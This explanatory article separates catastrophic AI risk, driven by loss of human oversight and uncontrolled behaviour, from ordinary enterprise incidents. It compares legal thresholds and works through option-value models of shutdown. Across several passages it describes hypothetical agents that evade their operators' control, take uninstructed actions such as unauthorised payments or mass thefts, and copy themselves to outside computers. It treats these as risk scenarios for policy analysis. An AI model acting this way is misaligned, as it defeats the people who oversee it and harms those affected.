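# Loss of human oversight and uncontrolled AI behaviour as catastrophic risks, and how they differ from ordinary enterprise AI incidents

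## Ordinary AI incidents in companies and the proposal for a separate class

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of harm so large and so hard to undo that it falls on society and exceeds what the responsible organisation can repair. Lawmakers, standards bodies and AI developers now distinguish this risk from the failures that companies using AI already manage, and they treat the loss of human oversight as one of its main causes. Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, judge it, and intervene effectively and in time. Oversight is lost when people can no longer see, judge or interrupt the system, even if it is behaving well. Uncontrolled behaviour, by contrast, occurs when a system acts outside the bounds its operators set and nobody stops it in time.

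Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write a program or answer a customer, whereas older business software did one job, such as scoring loan applications. Because the most capable models change every few months, California's legislature set a fixed threshold in its frontier AI law, which covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A year after the law passed, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries it out matters well beyond California.

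Companies also use such models as AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input, using tools to do things like run code or send messages. When a chatbot drafts a refund letter, a clerk still has to read and send it. An agent can look up the order, write and send the letter, and pay the refund without a clerk seeing any of it.

An ordinary enterprise AI incident is a failure whose harm the organisation can contain with its usual remedies. The standard examples are data leakage, bias and model drift. The case for a separate class of risk depends on how such incidents unfold in practice.

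### Data leakage, bias and drift

In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for the US intelligence agencies, sorts AI failures by whether anyone intended them, using a scheme from a 2021 white paper. The unintentional failures include data drift, discrimination, user error and "unauthorized decisions". The intentional ones include attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data.

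In security, data leakage is the exposure of confidential information to people with no right to it. (Machine-learning engineers use the term for test data that slips into training.) A model may reproduce private text from its training data, or an employee may paste source code into a public chatbot. The leak at OpenAI on 20 March 2023 came from a conventional software fault. ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat histories, and the company took the service offline. In an account published four days later, OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch stored user data. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer could go to the next user on the same connection. The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2 per cent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window: names,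 email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI patched the fault, added a check that stored data belongs to the user requesting it, searched its logs for affected accounts and notified their owners, who could have their cards replaced but could not undo the disclosure.

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people, unjustified by anything relevant to the decision. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in the journal *Science* on software that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score and automatically put forward those above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score (4.8 against 3.8). The software did not use race as an input, but its developers had trained it to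 predict medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers estimated that removing the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those put forward automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A single patient could hardly have noticed this. The researchers found it because they could compare scores with medical records across a whole hospital. They took the result to the manufacturer, which confirmed it on national data covering about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A trial version that predicted health as well as cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This is a good repair for future patients, but it does not help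 those the old score had already passed over.

Model drift is the decline in a model's performance after release as conditions diverge from those in its training data. Epic Systems, a hospital records software company, offers a model that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the model's alerts in 24 US hospitals just before and just after the first cases arrived. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients, and the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since severe Covid-19 can itself lead to sepsis. Wong and colleagues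 did not measure harm to patients, so the clearest burden was on the staff who had to answer the alerts. STAT, a medical news site, reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use.

Companies need not wait for staff to complain, because drift is easy to measure. Lenders have long used the population stability index for the purpose. The analyst divides cases into bins, for example by income or by score, and compares each bin's present share with the share it had when the developers built the model:

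PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no bin's contribution is negative, and a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another. Suppose half of a lender's applicants once fell into a lower-income bin and half into a higher one, and the split is now 70 to 30. The lower bin contributes 0.20 × ln(1.4), or about 0.067, and the higher bin contributes −0.20 × ln(0.6), or about 0.102. The sum is about 0.17, which is a moderate shift by the usual rule of thumb, where a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major shift. A split of 75 to 25 would give about 0.27, which counts as major.

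The thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 are conventions, and small samples can cross them by chance. More importantly, the index measures how far a distribution has moved, not whether the model's answers got worse or how much harm a wrong answer does. If the sepsis model's patients are split into those who triggered an alert and those who did not, a rise in the alerted share from 9 to 21 per cent gives an index of only about 0.12. A risk manager relying on the index alone might have left the change for the following month. But the company can compute the index every week against a known baseline, and no such baseline exists for a disaster that has not yet happened.

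### The incident cycle and its assumptions

The response to an incident is much the same whatever the failure: someone detects it, contains it, corrects the cause, and compensates the people it hurt. Most of this routine comes from computer security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued guidance on responding to incidents since 1991 (Nelson, 2026, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*), and revised its main document, SP 800-61, in 2025. Many organisations use the older four-phase version: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Compensation is not one of these phases and, when it happens, comes through courts, regulators, contracts or insurers.

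The industry has started to adapt the routine to AI. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a library of playbooks, such as one for detecting poisoned training data. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued in the programme for a NIST workshop (2026) that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent. In such attacks, the AI system is still the victim. The cycle can fail in a more basic way if one of four assumptions behind it is false.

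A company can respond to an incident only after someone notices it. ChatGPT's users could see the leak on their screens, and the sepsis alerts were designed to be noticed, but the bias in the health-care score became known only when outsiders obtained the records. Monitoring is weak even for everyday systems. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to collect the gaps and open questions in monitoring AI systems after release, and reported repeated calls for guidance on how to do it. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, holds that existing incident-response frameworks do not adequately address two situations peculiar to AI: decisions made for reasons that nobody can observe, and abnormal behaviour that nobody can control.

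The next assumption, about control, is that somebody can stop the system. OpenAI could take ChatGPT offline, and the hospital in Michigan could turn off its alerts and go back to the nurses' own judgement. Stopping a system gets harder as a company builds its work around it. Saul (2026) therefore advises teams to decide before any incident which parts they can isolate without breaking production, and to work out the consequences of doing nothing. According to Japan AISI, an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may end up suspending the whole system, which is safe for a chatbot but may not be for a hospital or a power grid.

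The cycle also assumes that the loss is bounded. The exposure of card details covered nine hours, affected a small share of subscribers, and ended when the service stopped. Large losses can be bounded too. Zillow, the US property website, wrote down about $304 million in the third quarter of 2021 on houses it had bought at prices its forecasts could not justify, then closed the buying business and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. This hurt shareholders and employees, but the company could lose only what it had put into the houses.

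Finally, the organisation must be able to repair the damage. A company can pay out no more than it owns or has insured, so victims or taxpayers bear any remaining losses. The damage must also be reversible. The health-care score incident was "contained" only from the company's point of view, because the manufacturer could correct its formula but a patient who had gone without extra care for a year could not get that year back. So ordinary incidents also do some lasting harm. They count as ordinary because that harm is small enough for the company, its insurer and the courts to go on working as before.

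### The Cloud Security Alliance's proposal

In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, proposed a separate class for incidents outside this pattern. *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) describes data leakage, bias, model drift and misuse as "familiar" risks that organisations already manage. It contrasts them with risks that have "large-scale, irreversible, and society-wide consequences", such as the loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour. It says a new approach is needed because traditional risk frameworks do not consider systems that act autonomously, use tools, and operate at scale across cloud services and critical infrastructure. It also argues that many existing safeguards are too abstract to validate, too static to capture what a running system does, and too narrow to deal with failures that spread through many systems.

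The distinction is somewhat blurred because the Alliance lists familiar risks by type of failure but describes catastrophic ones by their consequences, then illustrates them with causes. Those causes need not lead to catastrophe. An agent might, for example, escape its operators' oversight for an afternoon and do no damage. Misuse is on the list of familiar risks, but it would also include a terrorist attack carried out with the help of an AI model. The article offers no incident data or probability estimates to support the division. It is a launch notice for a programme, published by the association whose certification scheme the programme would extend.

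An earlier document on the Alliance's Labs site is more specific, though it is only a draft. It separates catastrophic risks from ordinary ones by three properties: they are irreversible, they exceed the organisation's means of repair, and they become harder to constrain later. In the incident cycle, these correspond to failures of correction, compensation and containment. The draft omits failures of detection, which is odd because the Alliance's leading example is the loss of oversight. A company that cannot see what its system is doing cannot begin the other steps.

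On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. They use the term "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, which an executive order tells federal agencies to say in place of artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies define such an incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or ensure human oversight. The AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the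 target.

The word "uninstructed" limits what this definition covers. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies regard the agent as having followed instructions, so the attack does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. An unauthorised payment that an agent makes on its own initiative does qualify, provided it is significant. The definition does not require harm to society, so an agent that sends a customer file to the wrong company on its own initiative could cause a control incident that is also, in its effects, an ordinary data leak.

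The Alliance's practical response is the Catastrophic Risk Annex, a set of safeguards, or controls, that independent auditors could check. The Annex will extend the Alliance's existing STAR for AI programme and AI Controls Matrix. STAR for AI is an assurance programme with a public registry where companies record how they manage AI risk. The matrix lists objectives that an organisation's controls should achieve. Version 1.1 contains 247 objectives in 18 domains, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*. The Alliance plans to select the objectives relevant to catastrophic risk, write new ones where there are gaps, and specify what evidence assessors should ask for, including evidence of whether a kill switch works under pressure.

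The CSAI Foundation, a non-profit that the Alliance launched for its AI work, runs the project. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds it, according to the Alliance's press release *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). The foundation's project page, *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, describes a group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security who write the safeguards and look for flaws in them. The page also uses the word "existential" to describe the harm, a stronger term than the Alliance used in its April article.

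The timetable of April 2026 had four phases:

| Period | Planned work |
|---|---|
| June to September 2026 | Catalogue of high-risk scenarios; wording of the safeguards; evidence requirements |
| October to December 2026 | Test procedures that give assessors consistent results |
| January to June 2027 | Pilot assessments with AI laboratories, companies and cloud providers; training of assessors |
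| July to December 2027 | Public registry entries; a report on the state of catastrophic-risk safeguards |

The schedule has since loosened. By the end of July, the CSAI Foundation planned to write the safeguards during 2026 and 2027 and run pilot audits in 2027, with completion still due in December 2027. On 5 August, halfway through the months originally set aside for writing the safeguards, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced the project again, this time in three phases, with the safeguards still to come. Virtualization Review had found no specific text for any of them when it covered the April announcement in *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026).

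The Cloud Security Alliance appears to have published none since August either. A weak sign of this is that its website still directed visitors to version 1.1 of the matrix in early December 2026. Expert groups often work for months before releasing a draft, so the project has not necessarily stalled. But until the group publishes its safeguards, outsiders cannot judge whether they differ in substance from those in the existing matrix or are the same ones with a more serious label.

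The Alliance's announcements also give no threshold for "large-scale". Some frontier AI laws give figures, and in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper cites more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

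## How large a harm must be to count as catastrophic

Casper's figures match those in California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Other institutions use different thresholds, some without a number. Under the European Union's AI Act, a single death can make a malfunction a "serious incident". OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

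California's act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and New York's RAISE Act, whose definitions appear in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), give identical figures. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's act, adopted in 2024, uses "systemic risk" for models and "serious incident" for events. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out a graded set of terms. OpenAI's threshold comes from its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for deciding when a model's dangerous abilities require stronger safeguards.

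| Definition | What counts | Number | Must one event cause it? | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | Death, serious injury, or damage to or loss of property, through one of three kinds of model conduct | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion | Yes, "a single incident" | Falls in share value; information already public in similar form; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute |
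| RAISE Act as amended, "catastrophic risk" | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Yes | As in SB 53, with a separate section on share value |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | Significant impact on the EU market, through a model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | None for the harm | No, but the effects must be able to spread at scale | Risks not specific to the most capable general-purpose models |
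| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | One death is enough | Yes, an incident or malfunction, which may cause the harm indirectly | Lesser harm to health, property or the environment |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | None | No, a series of events qualifies | Harm that could have happened but did not |
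| OECD, "AI disaster" | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society | None; the test is capacity to cope | No | Harm that leaves the community functioning |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Death, grave injury or economic damage | Thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No such condition | None |

### The three kinds of incident in SB 53

In California, a risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm is large enough and arises from a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute's wording requires both the amount of harm and the conduct,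 but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the amount and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives. On that reading, any evasion of control would count, however harmless.

Two of the three kinds depend on whether the model is under human oversight. Suppose a criminal steers a frontier model step by step through a theft of $2 billion. The theft falls outside the clause on unsupervised crime because a person is supervising, and the model has not evaded anyone's control because it is obeying its user. If the criminal instead gives an agent a single instruction and leaves it unsupervised, the theft probably qualifies, though the victims lose the same amount. The legislature may have left supervised crime to the criminal law because there is a defendant to punish. The third kind, expert help with weapons such as a nerve agent, counts however closely someone supervises the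 model, since the supervisor is the one who wants the weapon.

The same drafting leaves out some very large accidents. Suppose a frontier model sets drug doses in a chain of hospitals, no doctor checks them, and an error kills 120 patients. The death toll is well over 50, but the error involves no weapon and no evasion of control, and the list of crimes includes murder but not manslaughter. A careless error would therefore seem to fall outside the definition.

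The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the legislature's initial text, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. The term covered harm from weapons and from any conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A sufficiently reckless dosing error at a hospital could have met that test. This version did not treat evading control as a separate kind of critical harm.

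Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with California's wording almost verbatim, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports, and legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in. The resulting definition was broader in some ways and narrower in others. It lowered the threshold for the number of people harmed from 100 to 51 and added evasion of control, but shortened the list of crimes. When another person inflicted the harm, the original bill had held the developer responsible only if its activities were a "substantial factor" and that person's conduct was a foreseeable "probable consequence" of them. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the amended act replaces both tests with California's broader standard, under which the developer's work need only "materially contribute" to the harm.

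So an ordinary AI failure does not become catastrophic under these laws just by getting larger. The law firm Goodwin (2025) contrasts what SB 53 covers with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". A software fault that exposed the medical records of every Californian would still match none of the three kinds.

The exclusions narrow the definition further. Property includes intangible property, such as money in a bank account, but a fall in the value of shares does not count. Without that exception, a 2 per cent drop in the shares of a company worth $100 billion would exceed the money threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists this exception, along with those for publicly available information and lawful federal activity, among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. The exception for federal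 activity has no upper limit, so a lawful military use of a frontier model would not count as a catastrophic risk under California's definition, however many people it killed.

### Thresholds outside the state laws

The EU sets a numerical threshold for the computation used to train a model, but not for the harm. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The harm need only be "significant" and able to spread. A voluntary code of practice for developers is more specific. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) summarises the four systemic risks the code names: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code also lists features that help to identify such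 risks, including speed, a tendency to cascade and difficulty of reversal. California's SB 53 does not cover manipulation unless it takes the form of one of the crimes listed in the law.

The threshold for a "serious incident" in Europe is much lower than the threshold for a catastrophic one. One patient's death qualifies, and a breach of anti-discrimination law can qualify even if nobody is physically injured. Many failures that companies already handle as ordinary incidents would therefore count as serious incidents.

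The OECD's scale starts with the AI hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to harm. If harm follows, the event is an AI incident. It becomes a serious AI incident if, for example, someone dies or critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption, which is close to the EU's wording. The highest level is the AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. The OECD judges the scale of a disaster relative to the community or society affected, so no single figure could set the threshold for every case.

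OpenAI's threshold is the highest in the table. The company says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms. But a company that writes its own threshold has an interest in where it falls, and OpenAI's financial threshold is at least a hundred times California's. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used the term "catastrophic risk". Its financial threshold was the same, but its threshold for harm to people was only "many individuals", and its definition expressly included existential risk.

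These figures may change soon. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version still appears to be the current one, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a model under it and linked to it two weeks after the announcement. The statutes are also influencing OpenAI's wording. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and explains it partly as "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", a phrase that closely follows SB 53.

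### Global catastrophic and existential risk

Researchers who study threats to humanity use "catastrophic" for far larger harms. Chin defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global order. That death toll is tens of thousands of times California's threshold. To avoid confusion, many writers use "global catastrophic risk" for harm on this scale. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, suggests that a disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify, but one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in losses would not. Harm that meets OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" could also be too small to qualify.

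Chin defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the obvious example, but a permanent collapse that left survivors would also qualify. Existential risks are thus a subset of global catastrophic risks. Most global catastrophes, including the pandemics and world wars of the last century, were not existential.

How strongly evidence supports a claim of catastrophic risk depends on how "catastrophic" is defined. A test showing that a model could help steal a billion dollars is good evidence of catastrophic risk as California defines it, but very weak evidence of a threat to human survival.

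### Sixty million thefts of $20

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent built on a frontier model takes $20 from each of 60 million people, for a total of $1.2 billion. The conduct would be theft if a human did it, and money in a bank account is intangible property. The case would therefore meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk if the thefts count as "a single incident", a phrase the act does not define.

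The thefts are arguably not a single incident. Each has a different victim and happens at a different time, and the agent could have stopped after any of them. The word "single" must also exclude some losses, most naturally those that build up from many small events. New York's original bill had no such condition, so the thefts would have counted there once they totalled $1 billion. The amended act has the same clause as California's, so it is also unclear whether they would count under that act.

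The case for treating many acts as one incident seems stronger. The incident must involve a model "engaging in conduct", and conduct can consist of many acts. A cyberattack, which is listed in the same clause, often breaches thousands of computers, yet people still call it one attack. Since 2023, California's theft law has expressly allowed prosecutors to add up related thefts from different victims to reach the $950 threshold for grand theft, if one intention, one general impulse and one plan lie behind them. A court could borrow that test, although SB 53 doesn't mention it, and an agent that works through a list of accounts to meet one goal would probably satisfy it.

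The statute sets no time limit, but a court might more readily treat many small thefts as one incident if they happened within a day than if they were spread over two years. At one theft a second, a single agent would need 694 days to steal from 60 million people. A thousand copies working together would finish in under 17 hours.

A harder case involves no common plan. Suppose 60 million customers each run their own copy of an agent, and a flaw in the underlying model leads each copy, independently, to take $20 from a stranger. This is one incident of $1.2 billion if a shared cause is enough to make it a single incident, but 60 million incidents of $20 if a shared plan is required. Developers have to choose between these readings before any incident, when they decide which scenarios to include in their risk assessments. The narrower reading, which requires a shared plan, lets them leave out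 dispersed harm.

The OECD's criterion avoids the problem, because a series of events can be one AI incident. It also gives a different answer, that the thefts would not be a disaster, because society would cope. In a country the size of the United States, $1.2 billion is about 0.004 per cent of a year's economic output. Losing $20 would put few households in trouble, and banks could refund the money much as they do after card fraud. The thefts might still be a serious AI incident, given the harm to property.

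Whether the agent's $1.2 billion theft counts as a disaster depends on what happens next. If banks could not tell the agent's payments from real ones and froze all transfers for a week, employers could not pay wages and shops could not pay suppliers. The event could then qualify as a disaster, even though the amount stolen would be the same. A much smaller harm can also qualify, such as an AI-assisted chemical release that killed 40 people in a town of 500. It would be below California's threshold but would surely overwhelm the town.

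If catastrophic means beyond the responsible company's means to repair, the same $1.2 billion theft is a catastrophe at one developer and an expensive ordinary incident at another. SB 53 classes a frontier developer as "large" if its annual revenue, with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The loss would equal more than two years' revenue for a company just above that line, but only about nine days' revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

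### Is the number arbitrary?

The threshold of 50 does not mark a real difference between an incident with 50 victims and one with 51, and its history does not suggest that anyone derived it from evidence. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft of SB 53 that set the threshold at more than 100 deaths. The final act uses 50, and none of its sixteen opening findings explains the change or the choice of $1 billion. New York lowered its own figure when it adopted California's text.

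The dollar and casualty figures in each threshold are also hard to reconcile. Dividing dollars by casualties gives about $20 million per victim in SB 53, $10 million in New York's original bill, and roughly $100 million in OpenAI's framework. US regulators commonly value a statistical life at somewhat over $10 million when assessing safety rules. The comparison is rough, particularly because the thresholds count a serious injury the same as a death. Still, the figures differ by up to a factor of ten, so the drafters probably picked round numbers rather than working out how much financial loss is as bad as a death.

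The usual reply is that a developer must be able to tell whether a legal duty applies to it, and a state official must be able to show that it did. SB 53's rules for revising its definitions of frontier models and developers reflect this need. Each year, California's Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions are simple, whether a company can apply them before it begins training, and whether outsiders can verify the result. "Capacity to cope" would do badly on all three criteria. It is better suited to the OECD's purpose of helping governments classify and compare incidents than to a statute with penalties.

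This is a good argument for a numerical threshold, but it works less well for harm than for computing power, because a company can count training operations but can only estimate how many people would die in an attack that has not happened. The law also sets a figure for the size of the harm but not for how likely it must be to count as "foreseeable and material", so a developer can accept that an event would kill thousands and still argue that the risk is too remote to count. The annual review does not cover the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which will stay the same unless the legislature decides on its own to change them.

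The exact figure may matter less than either side thinks. An engineered pathogen could kill far more than 100 people and a refund error will kill none, so lowering the threshold from 100 deaths to 50 would not change how either is classified. The rule for what counts as one event matters much more. In the theft case, the loss to compare with the $1 billion threshold is either $1.2 billion or $20, depending on how a court reads "single incident".

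## What makes a harm irreversible, and why that changes the decision

The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes catastrophic risks partly by their irreversible consequences, but ordinary incidents can also be irreversible. Nobody can recall a customer file once copies are circulating, and OpenAI could not undo the exposure of some ChatGPT users' conversation titles to other users.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis all afternoon instead of working, for example, never gets the afternoon back. A definition this broad cannot help regulators decide which risks need special treatment, so they need a narrower one.

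### Permanent loss, unstoppable processes and lock-in

In discussions of AI risk, "irreversible" can mean any of three things. A permanent loss is one that nobody can undo, such as a death or the disclosure of a secret. An unstoppable process is an ongoing harm that nobody can halt. Lock-in is a lasting loss of the power to choose differently.

Permanent damage, loss of the ability to stop a process, and lock-in can occur separately. A nerve-gas attack may be over in an hour, but the deaths are permanent. A computer worm may keep spreading for years after its author has lost the ability to stop it, even if every victim can restore the damaged files from a backup. Lock-in can begin without any damage. Suppose a government hands its benefits system to AI agents and dismisses the officials who understood the rules. Ten years later the payments may still be correct, but if voters want a different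 system, nobody is left who could run one.

Ordinary and catastrophic incidents can both cause permanent loss, so permanent loss does not distinguish them. An unstoppable process is different because people cannot contain it, and the damage keeps growing while they look for a remedy. Risk scales often include this property as persistence, meaning how hard a harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Lock-in prevents correction because the people who discover the mistake no longer have the means to change course.

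Neither an unstoppable process nor lock-in is enough to make a harm catastrophic. A firm that cannot afford to leave its software supplier is locked in, but it bears most of the harm itself. A catastrophe can also occur without either property. A nerve-gas attack that killed 5,000 people would exceed both California's threshold and OpenAI's, even if it ended the same day. Either property may leave the responsible company unable to repair a harm, but that also depends on the harm's size.

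Sunstein instead distinguishes two conceptions of irreversibility. The first concerns flexibility. When people do not yet know how bad a harm will be, it is worth paying to keep the ability to prevent it. His main example is climate change, since some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. The second concerns losses that are different in kind from anything money can buy, such as the extinction of a species. He does not claim that such things are infinitely valuable, and he derives no particular policy from their distinctiveness. He later repeated the distinction in *Irreversibility* (2010), where he also mentions public health and medical practice. The flexibility argument, which economists worked out in the 1970s, bears more directly on decisions about deploying AI.

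### The value of being able to change course

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to preserve a natural area or develop it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, only the decision to preserve can be reversed. A government that keeps the forest can still build the road later, but it cannot get the old forest back once the road is built.

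Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the problem to two periods. The decision-maker either develops the land now or leaves it alone and decides again in the second period, after learning what development and preservation are worth. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the first and second periods. Developed land is represented by 1, undeveloped land by 0, and the facts that are still unknown by θ. E is the average over the possible values of θ.

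Value of developing now = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

Value of waiting = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

The second formula contains a maximum because someone who waits can pick the better course once θ is known. Someone who develops now has no choice left to make. A planner who forgets about learning would compare the average benefits of the two courses and commit to the higher one. The value this planner overlooks is

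Option value = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is never negative, because choosing the best course for each set of facts cannot do worse than choosing one course for all of them. This value does not depend on risk aversion. Fisher shows that it has the same form as the value, in finance, of being able to postpone an investment.

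The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a system earns $10 million in each of two periods. With probability 0.1 it proves harmful, and then it earns nothing in the second period and costs $150 million unless the operator withdraws it. The operator learns at the end of the first period whether the system is harmful, even if it is not running.

| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Average |
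|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, able to withdraw | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 19 |
| Deploy now, unable to withdraw | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 4 |
| Wait for the facts, then decide | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 | 9 |

If the operator can withdraw the system, deploying now is better than waiting, by 19 to 9. If the operator can't withdraw it, waiting is better, by 9 to 4. The odds and the size of the possible harm are the same in both cases.

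In the second case, waiting is worth 9, because the operator would turn the system on only after learning that it was harmless. An analyst who relied on averages would miss this. The system loses 6 on average in the second period (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150), so the analyst would conclude that a system left off in the first period should stay off. The analyst would therefore value waiting at 0 and prefer to deploy now, which is worth 4. Henry proved more generally that people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

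Deploying early brings in an extra 10 for certain but adds a risk of losing 150. If the system can't be withdrawn, deploying early is better than waiting only when the probability of harm is below one in 15, or about 6.7 per cent. The analyst who used averages would deploy early at any probability below 12.5 per cent, and would therefore make the wrong decision when the probability is between 6.7 and 12.5 per cent.

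Real ways of withdrawing a system are neither perfect nor useless. In this example, a shutdown procedure that worked one time in three would make deploying now as good as waiting. If the possible harm were 1,500 instead of 150, the procedure would have to work more than 93 per cent of the time. When the possible harm is large, a company therefore needs much better evidence that it can switch the system off.

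### When waiting teaches nothing

The case for waiting assumes that the operator will learn whether the system is harmful even without deploying it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher built their argument on it. The OECD likewise lists the chance to gather new information as a necessary element, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the operator can learn whether the system is harmful only by running it, waiting is worth 0 and deploying irreversibly is worth 4, so the recommendation changes from waiting to deploying, even though the harm is just as irreversible as before.

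A small trial may do better than either. Suppose the operator runs the system at a tenth of full scale, which earns 1 in the first period and reveals the facts. If the system is harmless, full deployment earns 10 in the second period. If it is harmful, the trial cannot be called off and the operator loses 15. The average is 1 + 9 − 1.5 = 8.5, nearly as good as waiting for facts that arrive on their own. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, argues similarly that pilots teach an organisation about its own use of the technology and leave the larger decision open, whereas waiting builds no experience. But the paper also cites earlier work on the conditions for treating a staged decision as an option, including a limit on the possible loss. A trial of a refund agent meets that condition, but a trial of a system that could copy itself onto outside computers might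 not, since the harm would no longer be proportional to the size of the trial.

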